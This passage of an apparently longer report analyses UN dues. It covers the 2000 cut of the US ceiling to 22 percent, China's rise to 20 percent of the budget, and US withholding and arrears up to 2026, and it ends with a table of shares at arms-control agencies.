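Helms and Holbrooke said the outcome would save American taxpayers over $100 million in 2001 and at least $170 million annually in later years. Those figures were reductions in what the UN billed the United States, not in what it paid. Under the 1994 limit, the United States had been paying 25 percent of peacekeeping costs whatever its official rate. When that rate fell from 31 percent to 28, the United States could still pay only 25, so its arrears grew more slowly but its peacekeeping spending did not change. The immediate cash saving was the $34 million on the regular budget.

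In exchange, the United States paid $926 million, most of which it already owed. This was $368 million less than the debt on the UN's books at the start of 1999, and some of the money probably went to other organisations. The other members made a more lasting concession by accepting higher annual bills. If the changes added $170 million a year to those bills, the total would pass $926 million in about five and a half years.

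The UN itself did better than the members who paid for the deal. Its budget did not shrink when the shares changed, and it received several hundred million dollars in overdue payments. It also shifted part of the peacekeeping bill from the United States, which had refused to pay it, to countries that were more likely to. On a $3 billion budget, each percentage point shifted could bring in $30 million a year that would otherwise have become arrears. Members also replaced a peacekeeping scale that had been out of date for most of its 27 years.

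Withholding almost certainly produced the 22 percent ceiling. Other governments had rejected it in 1999, nothing in the income data supported it, and several of them said openly that they were accepting it to get the arrears paid. The effect of withholding on the management reforms is harder to judge. Biden thought the UN would have made a number of them without pressure from Congress. He was more confident about the effect in Washington, and told the Senate that supporters of the UN who wanted to pay without conditions had not obtained a single penny for the back dues.

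The size of the concession also helps to explain the result. The dues cut cost the other members as a group $34 million a year, a low price for releasing $582 million, which would cover the extra dues for about 17 years. With the full peacekeeping cut added, the cost would have been around $225 million a year, and the same sum would have covered less than three years. The members granted all of the dues cut and about half of the peacekeeping cut, and Congress paid anyway. This suggests that withholding gave Congress real but limited leverage, and that the other members might have been able to hold out for better terms.

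### The precedent other members feared

If a large payer can build up a debt and then exchange payment for a permanently lower rate, it has a reason to do so again, and other payers have a reason to copy it. China joined the consensus, but its delegate said his country could not accept the practice of imposing things on others. Venezuela deplored the main contributor's methods. Nigeria, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, praised Holbrooke but appealed to the United States to pay in full and stop jeopardizing the UN.

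The Assembly tried to keep the concession from spreading. In resolution 55/5 C, it stressed that the new ceiling should have no automatic implication for the UN's specialised agencies or the International Atomic Energy Agency. Those bodies have their own budgets and scales of assessment, and a lower American share there would have required other governments to pay more again.

Helms regarded the approach as a model. In the Senate debate of February 2001, he said Congress should next pursue continued limits on the UN's budget, cuts to its public information office and close scrutiny of a plan to renovate its headquarters for more than $1 billion. He also said that Congress had mandated almost every recent UN reform. A proposed House resolution urged the US representative to seek an American share below 22 percent for 2004–2006, according to LegiList, a website that tracks legislation. The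 Assembly left the ceiling at 22 percent.

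## How did China's share reach 20 percent, and what happens if it reaches 22?

When the Assembly lowered the ceiling in December 2000, China's share of the regular budget was less than 1 percent, according to CGTN's *Graphics* (2025), a page from the Chinese state broadcaster. Japan, then the second-largest payer, owed about twenty times as much. China overtook Japan in 2019 and now owes 20.004 percent. The last three scales of assessment added twelve of those twenty percentage points.

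The table gives the percentage shares of the United States, Japan and China in each scale since then. Shares changed slightly from year to year in 2001–2003, so the table uses the 2001 figures for that scale.

| Scale | United States | Japan | China | Two largest payers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 25.00 | 20.57 | 1.00 | 45.57 |
| 2001–2003 | 22.00 | 19.63 | 1.54 | 41.63 |
| 2004–2006 | 22.00 | 19.47 | 2.05 | 41.47 |
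| 2007–2009 | 22.00 | 16.62 | 2.67 | 38.62 |
| 2010–2012 | 22.00 | 12.53 | 3.19 | 34.53 |
| 2013–2015 | 22.00 | 10.83 | 5.15 | 32.83 |
| 2016–2018 | 22.00 | 9.68 | 7.92 | 31.68 |
| 2019–2021 | 22.00 | 8.56 | 12.01 | 34.01 |
| 2022–2024 | 22.00 | 8.03 | 15.25 | 37.25 |
| 2025–2027 | 22.00 | 6.93 | 20.00 | 42.00 |

### Why China's share grew so fast

The UN calculates dues from both total income and income per person, so when a large, poor country grows quickly, its dues rise faster than its economy.

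In the late 1990s China's income per person was below $1,000, while the average for UN members in the 2001–2003 scale was $4,851, so China received a discount of more than 63 percent. For the current scale, China's income per person is $11,683 and the average is $11,685, according to the UN committee's combined figures for its two averaging periods, so the discount has almost disappeared. Losing a 63 percent discount multiplies dues by about 2.7. China's share has grown thirteenfold since 2001, and most of the remaining factor of nearly five must come from its larger share of world income.

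Exchange rates helped raise China's share for part of this period. China held the yuan at about 8.3 to the dollar until mid-2005 and then let it climb to about 6.1 by early 2014. That change alone made Chinese incomes about a third larger in dollars. But the currency had almost no net effect between 2017 and 2022, when Chinese prices rose by 2.4 percent a year in both yuan and dollars.

The exchange rate mattered much more for Japan. Japanese output grew slightly in real terms over the same years, but its dollar value shrank by 2.7 percent a year, almost entirely because the yen fell. The yen's fall therefore explains part of the wide gap between the second and third payers.

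In the latest increase, China's share of UN dues rose by 31.1 percent, from 15.254 to 20.004 percent, while its share of members' income rose by only 10.6 percent. The larger income share accounts for about 1.8 of the 4.75 extra points. About 2.9 more came from the adjustments made to income shares before the ceiling is applied, mainly the low-income adjustment. These adjustments took about two points off China's share in 2022–2024 and now add nearly one. In the calculation based on three years of income, China's income per person is now above the average, so China has lost its discount and helps pay for other countries' discounts. In the six-year calculation, it is still just below the average.

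The points passed on from the United States account for very little of the increase, probably less than 0.1 points, because China was already absorbing some of them in the previous scale. In total, though, the ceiling step adds 0.630 points to China's share, about $20 million a year, so China covers nearly a fifth of the American reduction.

The change also affects other organisations that use the UN scale. At the World Health Organization (WHO), China's dues were set to rise from $87.6 million in 2025 to $137.8 million in 2026, according to Health Policy Watch's *China's 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*. About 31 percentage points of that 57 percent increase came from the new scale alone. The rest came from a plan to raise every member's dues by 20 percent. China, one of only two states to oppose the plan at the WHO's board, cited a sluggish world economy, though its position in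 the scale also gave it an obvious reason to object.

### The budget is as concentrated as it was in 2001

The lower ceiling cut the combined share of the two largest payers by three points. Japan's long relative decline then cut it by another ten, without any change in the rules. The UN was least dependent on its top two payers in 2016–2018, when they owed less than a third of the budget. The ceiling had very little effect in that period, moving fewer points away from the United States than in any other scale.

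China's rise has since brought the combined share of the two largest payers back up to 42.00 percent, slightly more than in 2001 and 3.6 points less than in 2000. The drop since 2000 is larger if the third payer is included. The top three now owe 49 percent, down from about 55 percent in 2000, when Germany, the third payer, owed almost 10 percent.

In 2000 the second-largest payer was Japan, an American ally, and now it is China, a rival. The Soviet Union, also a rival, was the second-largest payer until Japan passed it in 1986 (The Japan Times, 2024). But by then the Soviet share was only about a tenth of the budget, half of China's share today.

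China, unlike Japan, has a permanent seat on the Security Council, and with it a veto. China and the United States, the two largest payers today, would keep their seats however far behind they fell on their dues.

Rivals are also likely to want incompatible things in return for their money. In April 2026, Washington told the UN that it would not release the billions it owed unless the organisation cut costs and took steps to counter Chinese influence, according to GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"*. China's mission replied that the root cause of the UN's financial trouble was its largest contributor's unpaid dues. When Congress demanded a lower ceiling in the 1990s, other members could meet that demand by paying more. A demand to reduce China's influence is harder to meet, because a concession that secures the US share of 22 percent may annoy China, which pays 20 percent of the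 budget.

Allies, however, can act together more easily than rivals. If in 2000 the United States and Japan had jointly threatened to stop paying, they would have put almost half the budget at risk in support of a single demand. The United States and China are much less likely to make a joint threat.

The United States and China could still hurt programmes that neither values, even without coordinating. Raphaël Viana David, who studies UN funding at the International Service for Human Rights, found cases of China and Russia blocking or cutting money for human rights investigations. He thinks the United States wants a "trimmed-down UN" closer to its own priorities.

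Viana David looks to the European Union as a counterweight. Its 27 members together owe a little over 22 percent of the regular budget, about as much as the United States. But they do not have to act together, and their money gives them leverage as a bloc only when they do.

If the United States leaves an organisation, China's share of the remaining dues rises further. The WHO expected about $537 million in dues for 2026 without the United States, and China's $137.8 million would be about 26 percent of that. This share can exceed the WHO scale's 22 percent maximum because the maximum applies to shares of the amount billed to the full membership, not of what is left after a large payer leaves.

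### The vote of December 2024

The Assembly usually tries to settle the scale by consensus. In December 2024, Russia surprised the Fifth Committee by asking for a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.72 Billion Budget for 2025*. The committee approved the scale by 151 to 5 with one abstention. The full Assembly adopted it the same day by 157 to 5, with Cameroon and Guinea abstaining and 29 members not voting. Russia, Belarus, Comoros, Nicaragua and Sudan voted against. The United States and China both voted in favour, although the new scale raised China's dues by almost a third.

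Russia's delegate accused the UN of double standards in collecting statistics and proposed an amendment to hold programme managers accountable when population figures and other data conflicted with UN resolutions. The amendment failed by 21 votes to 67, with 51 abstentions. Hungary, speaking for the European Union, said the Fifth Committee's job was to set the formula, not to question the data.

A dispute in the Committee on Contributions six months earlier shows more clearly what was at stake. One member wanted the Committee to reassign income and population between countries in a series of territorial disputes. The figures for Mayotte, a French island that Comoros claims, would have moved from France to Comoros, which probably explains why Comoros voted with Russia. The member also wanted the Committee to use Russia's latest census. Another member objected because that census counted the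 people of Crimea. The Committee lacked a quorum and could not vote, and the rest of its members did not support the proposal.

Russia also had money at stake. Its share of world income slipped from 1.914 to 1.911 percent between the two scales, but its dues rose by 12.2 percent. Like China's, its income per person had risen above the average in the three-year calculation. A larger population figure would lower its income per person and might bring back its discount. That does not prove that money was the motive, but it makes a dispute about census figures easier to understand.

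None of the five members that voted against the scale cited the ceiling in their recorded reasons. Criticism of the ceiling came from members that voted in favour. Egypt, speaking for the African Group, called it an "aberration" that benefits only one country and should be rectified.

### What China says about the method

China's main complaint is that developing countries are paying too much. In October 2024 its deputy permanent representative, Dai Bing, told the Fifth Committee that the combined share of the Group of 77 and China would be nearly four times what it had been 15 years earlier, while the share of developed countries kept falling. He called this "neither reasonable nor fair" and said it violated the principle of capacity to pay (CGTN 2024).

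The comparison is less persuasive than it sounds, because most of the bloc's increase is China's own. China's share rose from 3.19 to 20.00 percent in those 15 years because its economy grew and its people became less poor, which is how capacity to pay is supposed to work. Dai has a better case on the ceiling, since China pays $20 million a year towards a reduction for a richer country.

Some members of the Committee on Contributions have argued that a country's share of world income does not fully reflect what it can afford, and that the method should give more weight to income per person. That would suit a country like China, with a very large economy and average incomes. But the existing low-income adjustment has started to work against China. In the three-year calculation, China would now gain if the UN gave poorer countries smaller discounts.

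China has not asked for that, at least in public. It negotiates alongside the Group of 77, whose members mostly benefit from the discounts. The group said in 2021 that the core elements of the method, including the low-income adjustment, were not negotiable. If China stays above the average income, its financial interest will conflict with its position as a leader of developing countries.

### Is China close to 22 percent?

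China has probably already reached the ceiling in the three-year calculation, as the uneven increases in the ceiling step suggest. The published averages imply that its three-year share would have been about 22.4 percent if the ceiling had applied only to the United States. The six-year result of about 18 percent brought the average down to 20.004 percent.

Whether China reaches 22 percent in both calculations next time depends heavily on which side of the average income it falls, and it is unusually close to that line. A country just above the line pays a surcharge, which the United Nations committee put at 13.6 percent, to help fund the low-income discounts. For a country with 18 percent of world income, that adds about 2.5 points, or $80 million a year. The committee noted that the method produces considerable turbulence when countries cross the line.

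Some rough figures show the effect, if everything else stays as it is in the current scale:

| China's share of members' income | Income per person | China's share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 17 percent | Slightly below average | About 17.5 |
| 17 percent | Slightly above average | About 20 |
| 19 percent | Slightly above average | 22, reduced from about 22.6 |

To reach the ceiling, China needs both an above-average income per person and about 18.5 percent of members' combined income. But on World Bank figures, its share of world output at market exchange rates fell from a little over 18 percent in 2021 to about 17 percent in 2023 and 2024, because the yuan weakened and Chinese prices stagnated while prices elsewhere rose. If the UN keeps its present averaging periods, the 2028–2030 scale will use average incomes over 2023–2025 and 2020–2025. On those numbers, China is unlikely to reach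 22 percent, and its share of dues may even fall, although its economy has kept growing in real terms.

This is an estimate, not an official projection. The Committee reruns the formula with newer income data between scales, and the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions, 85th session (2–20 June 2025)* (2025) includes such an update. These updates do not change any country's bill before 2028, but they give governments an early indication of the next scale.

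### What a second capped state would change

If China's share passes 22 percent, say, in the 2030s, the ceiling would apply to both China and the United States. Together they would owe 44 percent of UN dues, and the other 191 members would owe 56 percent.

The other 191 members would cover any amount above 22 percent in proportion to their shares. If China's uncapped share were 25 percent, the three extra points would come to about $96 million a year at today's prices. Japan would pay about $11.5 million of that, Germany $9.4 million, the United Kingdom $6.6 million and India nearly $2 million. If the US economy then grew relative to the rest of the world, the American reduction would grow too, and the 191 members would have to cover the whole increase because China would no longer absorb any of it.

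These countries would be worse off than if China had no cap, but not necessarily worse off than they are now. China's rise has been lowering their bills. Between the last two scales, Germany's share of world income fell by 3.3 percent and its dues fell by 6.9 percent. Japan's share fell by 10.5 percent and its dues by 13.7 percent. The additional fall in dues probably came mostly from China, which had started to pay for the low-income discounts in one of the two calculations. A cap on China would limit further savings of this kind.

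Reaching the 22 percent ceiling would not by itself save China money overall. In the three-year calculation, China's share was about 21.5 percent before the UN redistributed the American points above the ceiling. Those points pushed China over 22 percent, and the ceiling then cut its share back to 22, still about half a point more than before the ceiling step. Without any ceiling, the United States would also help pay for the low-income discounts, which would lower China's share further. By a rough calculation, China would need about a fifth of members' income before the ceiling saved it money overall. Until then, Egypt's complaint that the ceiling benefits only one country would remain essentially correct.

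The Assembly might also have to clarify its rules. The written method refers throughout to a single "ceiling Member State", which is exempt from the surcharge that funds the low-income discounts. Extending that exemption to China would be circular, because China would reach 22 percent only with the surcharge. Without it, China's share would drop to about 20 percent, below the ceiling. The sensible reading is that China should pay the surcharge first and then have its share capped, and the current figures suggest that the UN's statisticians used that order. But the difference is about two percent of the budget, and a government that stood to gain could argue for the other reading.

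### The negotiations of 2027

The Committee on Contributions should produce the figures for 2028–2030 at its 2027 session, and the Fifth Committee would then negotiate over them that autumn.

The Assembly has also asked the Committee for recommendations on the method itself by then. But in June 2025 the Committee put off almost every question about the formula and decided to consider further "the scope of any reform", according to the United Nations' *Sessions* page. The summary there lists no proposal for a different maximum rate.

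Most proposals the Committee has discussed concern the low-income adjustment. One would lower the income line so that fewer middle-income countries get a discount. With a line of $4,125 instead of $11,473, the adjustment would shift about 3 percent of the budget between members in the six-year calculation, instead of 8.5 percent. Rich countries would save money, and countries such as Brazil would pay more. China would lose its small remaining discount in the six-year calculation but pay a much lower surcharge. Other members have suggested smoothing the jump in dues at the income line, for instance by spreading the cost of the discounts over all members, as the UN did before 1979. Opponents say that most changes in dues reflect real growth and that the six-year average already softens the jump.

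The second cap, which would limit how far any country's dues can exceed its share of world income, would benefit Japan and Germany but probably cost China money. China's dues are only about 8 percent above its income share, so a 20 percent limit would not lower them, and China would have to pay part of what other countries no longer paid. The Committee has also asked the UN's statisticians to calculate the effect of a version that applies only to the Group of 77 and China.

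The main pressure on the 22 percent ceiling comes from developing countries. When the Group of 77 listed the elements it called untouchable in 2021, it included the minimum rate and the special ceiling for the least developed countries, but not the maximum rate. The group has over 130 members, and the Assembly decides budgetary questions by a two-thirds majority, so in principle the group could raise the ceiling. The custom of deciding by consensus has made that unlikely. Russia's request in 2024 weakened the custom a little, and the European Union complained at the end of that session that votes on budget matters were becoming more common.

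Raising the ceiling would also make the budget more concentrated. If the UN had applied a 25 percent maximum to the current scale, the United States would owe 25 percent and China about 19.5, for a combined 44.5 percent instead of 42. Most other members would pay less, but the UN would lose more if Washington stopped paying. Brett Schaefer, a former member of the Committee on Contributions, told GZERO Media that the UN could become less vulnerable by spreading its costs more widely. That would mean lowering the ceiling and asking developing countries, which already call it an aberration, to pay more.

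## Has the lower ceiling stopped large payers from withholding?

The lower ceiling has not stopped large payers from withholding. For about fifteen years after the ceiling fell to 22 percent, the United States paid most of what the UN charged it, though usually late. It began building up new peacekeeping debt in 2017, and in 2025 it stopped paying its regular budget dues. On 30 September 2026 it owed $1.31 billion to the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026). China still pays in full, but months after the deadline.

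### Fifteen years of near-full payment

American regular budget payments come late partly because of an earlier round of withholding. The UN sends its bills in January, but the American fiscal year starts in October. The State Department also pays its UN dues on a deferred basis, a practice that goes back to the Reagan administration's withholdings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026). The UN therefore typically waits until the last months of the year for American money. The Helms-Biden deal addressed old debts but did not change this schedule.

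Peacekeeping dues were harder to pay in full because the UN charged the United States more than the 25 percent that the 1994 law allowed. Congress often raised the limit for a few years at a time. The UN also bills members for the projected cost of each mission and later credits them with any money left over. The State Department put its credits towards the part of the bill that Congress would not fund. The Congressional Research Service (2017) put the UN's rate at 28.47 percent and the American limit at 27.14 percent. After credits, the limit left only about $2.6 million of the 2016 bill unpaid.

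Neither method reduced the oldest debts. In 2024 the United States still had about $328 million in peacekeeping arrears from before 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2024).

### The peacekeeping debt after 2017

In 2017 Congress stopped raising the 25 percent limit on US peacekeeping payments, and the first Trump administration stopped using credits to pay more than that. The UN's 2024 rate of 26.94 percent was less than two points above the limit, but the peacekeeping budget was about $6 billion a year, and by April 2024 the United States had built up more than $1.1 billion in new arrears.

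President Joe Biden allowed the wider use of credits again in 2021. He also asked Congress for $300 million to start repaying the new debt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues*, and his request for 2024 would have covered the full peacekeeping bill. Congress kept to 25 percent, and Biden asked for no more than that in his request for 2025.

The regular budget was less affected in these years. The first Trump administration proposed deep cuts and withheld money from UN human rights bodies, but Congress gave most UN bodies more than the president had requested. Holt (2019), a former US diplomat, told Congress that American policy and money had helped UN missions and reforms, and that the growing arrears were doing harm.

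### The stoppage of 2025–2026

In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of American participation in all international organisations. The review was due within 180 days but was still unfinished in April 2026. That month Schaefer told a House subcommittee that the administration had withheld most payments to the UN system in the meantime (*Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations*, 2026). The president's budget request for 2026 would have ended American funding for the UN's regular budget and peacekeeping, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2025).

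Congress led the withholding in the 1990s, but this time the executive branch did. Congress went along with part of it by cancelling some UN funds it had already approved. But by January 2026 both houses had agreed to fund UN programmes that the White House wanted to eliminate, according to Devex's *US funding pledge insufficient to avert UN financial woes*. A lower share may help persuade a reluctant legislature to approve a payment, but it does little if the president withholds money the legislature has approved.

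In late January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned all 193 UN ambassadors of "imminent financial collapse". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the United States then owed the regular budget nearly $2.2 billion, including its bill for 2026, and that the debts went back only to the end of 2024. The United States had apparently been paying most of its earlier regular budget bills late but more or less in full, so stopping payment was a sharp break from its past practice.

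In February the administration paid $160 million. Around that time, UN officials said the United States accounted for 95 percent of regular budget arrears, according to Arab News' *US pays about $160m of the nearly $4 billion it owes*. By the end of April, its share of all unpaid regular dues was 73 percent. The April figure is probably lower because it includes bills for 2026, which many other members had not yet paid either.

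Accounts of the first year differ slightly. The Associated Press reported that the administration paid the UN nothing in 2025, in a story ABC News carried as *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026). Schaefer says the administration had paid $684 million for peacekeeping by April 2026. Either that money arrived early in 2026 or the Associated Press meant only the regular budget.

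### The $725 million payment

On 4 August 2026 the State Department told Congress it planned to pay $725 million to the regular budget and $125 million towards operations in Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The UN received $102 million for peacekeeping on 11 September and the $725 million four days later, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). That left the United States owing $1.312 billion to the regular budget, which equals its whole bill for 2026 plus about $545 million from earlier years.

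The size of the payment suggests that Washington wanted to keep its vote in the General Assembly. The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt* reports that Eugene Chen, a former UN official, had warned that the United States would probably lose the vote in January 2027 without further payments. Schaefer puts the combined American bill for 2026 at about $2.2 billion, so the Article 19 threshold for losing the vote, two years' dues, is roughly $4.4 billion. The September payments cut the debt from about $5.1 billion to just under $4.3 billion. A UN spokesman confirmed that the United States no longer risked losing its vote in 2027.

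If that was the motive, Article 19 did more than the ceiling to make the United States pay. But Article 19 is a weak rule for collecting dues, because a member can remain almost two years behind for as long as it likes without losing anything.

In April the administration reportedly told other governments that it would pay a "significant" part of its debt in 2026 if Guterres made reforms that included changing the UN pension system and cutting more senior posts. Washington did not say in August whether he had done enough. Some Republicans in Congress thought he had not, and complained about the UN's staffing and what they saw as its ideological positions. The administration was also still withholding $153.4 million for policy reasons, including $10.6 million meant for the Human Rights Council.

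The September payment has not ended the crisis. According to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026), Guterres proposed a 2027 budget of $3.3 billion on 13 October, which the UN counts as a 1.2 percent cut, but efficiency savings will not be enough to solve the cash shortage. A week later India called the level of unpaid dues unacceptably high and said peacekeeping finances were "more worrisome", according to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026).

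### What the cash shortage did to the UN

The Assembly adopted a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, about 7 percent less than the previous year's $3.72 billion, and the UN abolished about 2,900 posts on 1 January. The Congressional Research Service puts the budget cut at 15 percent, but that was Guterres's proposal, according to *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus.

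A smaller budget did not solve the problem, because the UN still had to collect the money. In early July its controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said cash for the regular budget would run out at the end of August. He planned to hold the September meeting of world leaders by "scrounging around and stopping other payments", according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026). After that the UN would depend mainly on the United States and China.

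One of the UN's own rules made the shortage worse. For 75 years the UN had to credit unspent money against its members' next bills, even when the money was unspent because it had never arrived. Suppose the budget is $100 and a member that owes 22 percent pays nothing. The UN can spend only $78, but under the old rule it had to credit the missing $22 to all its members, including the one that had not paid. The next bills would then total only $78. If the same member kept refusing, the UN would collect about $61 in that round and $47 in the one after. Partial payments slowed the real decline, but each year of non-payment still reduced what the UN could later collect from everyone else.

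On 30 June 2026 the Assembly approved a four-year trial in which the UN returns unspent money only if it has the cash, as Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026) reported. Without the change, the UN would have given up $420 million of its regular budget, about an eighth of the total, in January 2027. It would also have lost $225 million for peacekeeping in July 2026 and another $900 million a year later, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026).

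Under the old rule, reliable payers received most of the credits for money that the United States had withheld, which lowered their next bills. In the example above, the change raises their second-round bill from $61 to $78. By accepting this increase, they have made American withholding a little less damaging.

Ramanathan compared the UN to a boat that could now reach the coast for repairs but was too weak to keep sailing. Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026) also warned that severe funding problems remained.

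### Which changes did Washington ask for?

The administration's stated aims include lower staff pay and benefits, changes to the pension fund, fewer peacekeeping missions and stronger internal oversight. It also wants the UN to concentrate on peace and security.

Schaefer credits American pressure with the $270 million budget cut, the loss of 2,900 posts, better oversight of building projects, and the merging or ending of some UN envoys' jobs. He says this pressure also led Guterres to cut peacekeeping budgets by 15 percent and personnel by 25 percent.

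Washington wanted a smaller UN, but the UN would have had to shrink anyway after losing more than a fifth of its income. Guterres launched his reform programme, UN80, in March 2025, a month after Washington began its review. He was probably both trying to satisfy the Americans and preparing for a year without their money. The changes to the envoys and building projects are better evidence of American influence, since a general lack of cash would not by itself lead the UN to change those in particular.

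The effect on human rights work is also hard to attribute. In December 2025 more than 40 countries complained that the cuts fell disproportionately on it. That outcome suits the United States, which has left the Human Rights Council and wants the UN to do less outside peace and security. But human rights work could also have been cut more because it had fewer defenders when money ran short.

The shortage caused the delayed payments and the search for cash in the summer of 2026. It also led to the new rule on unspent funds, which limits the harm a non-paying member can do.

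Some American demands had produced little by mid-2026. Congress required written agreements giving US auditors access to the financial data of each international organisation the US funds, but in June the State Department reported that no UN body had signed one. In January the department's inspector general had found that the responsible bureau struggled to identify practical ways to measure progress on UN management reform. The US government may therefore not know how much reform its withholding has brought about.

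### China pays in full, but late

China finished paying its 2026 regular budget dues of $641 million on 1 September, nearly seven months after the 8 February deadline, according to the United Nations payment record. It seems to have paid in instalments, because by the end of April it had paid about a third and still owed $429 million, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?* The rest would cover about six weeks of UN spending, and it arrived just as the UN controller expected the money to run out.

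Late payment is common. Only 55 of the 193 members met the deadline in 2026. Germany and the United Kingdom were among them, and France and Italy missed it by less than a week, but Japan paid in May and Saudi Arabia in October. China's delay matters far more than a small state's because it leaves a fifth of the budget missing for much of the year.

The membership as a whole has become more reliable since 2001. By the end of June that year, 92 members had paid in full, compared with 119 by the same date in 2026. The number that had paid in full by the end of December rose from 135 in 2001 to 151 in 2025. The UN still came close to running out of money because its two largest contributors had not paid.

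JURIST's *HRW report says UN funding crisis from unpaid dues puts human rights* (2026) attributes China's delays largely to a desire for control over UN issues. That is possible, but lateness alone is weak evidence of it, because governments also pay late for routine reasons such as their budget calendars. American officials and legislators have repeatedly said what they want in return for payment, while China has not openly tied a payment date to a demand in the same way.

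The evidence about budget negotiations is stronger. Raphaël Viana David found cases in which China and Russia blocked or cut money for human rights investigations. China did not have to withhold dues to do this, because a member can bargain in the Fifth Committee whether or not it has paid.

China has publicly argued against treating UN80 as mainly a cost-cutting exercise. In December 2025 it joined a group of developing countries in saying that the reform should prioritize development. This is consistent with its position on human rights spending, since a government can defend the overall budget while trying to move money away from the parts it dislikes.

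China's payments matter more now that the American ones are unreliable. If both arrive late, the UN has to operate for months on little more than half its income. China could then gain influence from when it pays, without refusing to pay. Other governments would have reason to worry about offending China in the summer, even if it made no threats.

### Does a smaller share lead to less withholding?

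Biden argued in 2001 that lower rates would help sustain support for the UN in Congress. The record since the 1980s looks like this:

| Period | US regular budget share | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–2000 | 25 percent | Withheld dues to press for reforms; came close to losing its vote in 1999 |
| 2001–2016 | 22 percent | Paid most of its old debts and most of its new dues, often late |
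| 2017–2024 | 22 percent | Paid most regular dues, but ran up over $1.1 billion in peacekeeping arrears |
| 2025 to September 2026 | 22 percent | Stopped regular budget payments, then paid $885 million |

The second row fits Biden's forecast, but the fourth does not. Congress began its large withholdings eleven years after the 25 percent ceiling first applied in 1974, and the new peacekeeping debt began sixteen years after the 22 percent ceiling first applied in 2001. Under both ceilings, the United States eventually fell about two years behind. Comparing years is fairer than comparing dollar amounts because the UN's budgets have grown so much.

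That growth is one reason the percentage may matter less than it seems. At 2001 prices, 22 percent of the regular budget was about $250 million a year, and in 2026 it was $767 million. If American politicians react to the size of the bill, budget growth erased the saving from the lower ceiling long ago, although inflation accounts for much of the increase.

The best evidence for Biden's view comes from 2017–2024, when the same governments in Washington mostly paid their regular budget dues, which the UN charged at a rate Congress had accepted, but underpaid for peacekeeping, where the UN charged more than the 25 percent limit in US law. If the UN had charged 25 percent, most of the $1.1 billion in new arrears would not have existed.

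However, Congress had the same law on its books before 2017 and repeatedly set it aside, so the gap between the two rates became a debt only when American politicians no longer wanted to close it. The lower ceiling also did not protect the regular budget in 2025, when the administration objected to much of what the UN does. Lowering the ceiling can resolve a dispute about whether the United States pays too much, but it cannot satisfy a president who does not want to fund the organisation.

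It is hard to conclude more than this from one country's history. The ceiling has stayed at 22 percent since 2001, while American behaviour has changed several times, mostly with changes of government or in the mood of Congress, so the ceiling cannot explain those changes. It might still have made withholding rarer or smaller, but nobody can observe what the same presidents would have done had the ceiling stayed at 25 percent. The ceiling also fell when Congress released money for old debts, and months before the attacks of 11 September made American leaders more interested in UN support. Any of these three events could have improved American payments in the years that followed.

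A convincing test would need several large payers whose shares changed at different times while their politics stayed the same. China and Japan are the closest examples. China's share rose from 1.5 to 20 percent, and it still pays in full. Japan's fell from nearly 20 percent to 7, and it paid in full in 2026, though over three months late. Neither case suggests that a country's share has much effect on whether it pays, but both governments have other reasons to stay in good standing.

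### The case for a new Helms-Biden deal

Schaefer, by contrast, argues that withholding has been the most effective way to make the UN restrain its budget and improve oversight, and he calls the Helms-Biden law its most prominent success. He proposed a new version of the law in 2022, before the present crisis, and in April 2026 urged Congress to link payment of the arrears to specific reforms.

He does not defend how the administration has withheld money. He told the subcommittee that organisations had become used to late American payments, but that receiving nothing is very disruptive. He thinks delay and uncertainty have weakened American influence. He proposes that the United States publish its conditions and pay when the UN meets them. The conditions would include a 25 percent cap on the American share of peacekeeping costs, UN salaries in line with those of the US civil service, and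 more Americans in senior posts. He also wants Congress to write the conditions into law, as it did in 1999.

Withholding dues until stated conditions are met is a better bargaining strategy than an open-ended stoppage. Other governments have no reason to make concessions if they do not know what Washington wants or doubt that it will pay afterwards. A stoppage without clear terms makes more sense for a government that mainly wants a smaller UN, because the lack of money forces cuts without anyone having to agree to them.

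Some members of Congress oppose both approaches. They want the United States to pay in full and on time because they think withholding makes it harder to argue for reform at the UN and allows China and Russia to gain influence there. The United States lost its seat on the UN's budget advisory committee in 1996, which supports their view. Schaefer could reply that the reforms of 2000 came anyway and the United States regained the seat.

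Unlike when they made the first deal, other members now know that the United States can take a permanently lower share and still fall two years behind again. They have good reason to demand stronger guarantees in a new deal, but a law passed by Congress cannot stop a later president from withholding the money.

Schaefer's peacekeeping demand would cost other members a modest amount. Lowering the American share from 26.14 to 25 percent would shift about $58 million a year to them at the current budget, in exchange for progress on a debt of nearly $3 billion. If the other permanent members of the Security Council covered that amount in proportion to their regular shares, as they do for poorer countries' discounts, China would pay about two-thirds of it. The United States would then need China to agree to pay more.

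## What have threats to stop paying achieved in smaller international agencies?

The United States and China together also owe more than 40 percent of the dues at three smaller organisations that check whether states keep arms control agreements. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical sites and verifies the destruction of chemical weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors that can detect a nuclear test. The table gives the two countries' shares of dues in 2026, in percent.

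| Organisation | United States | China | Together | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | 22.0 | 20.2 | 42.2 | 22 |
| IAEA (base rates) | 25.0 | 19.2 | 44.2 | 25 |
| CTBTO (estimate) | 22.0 to 22.6 | 20.5 to 20.7 | About 43 | About 22 |

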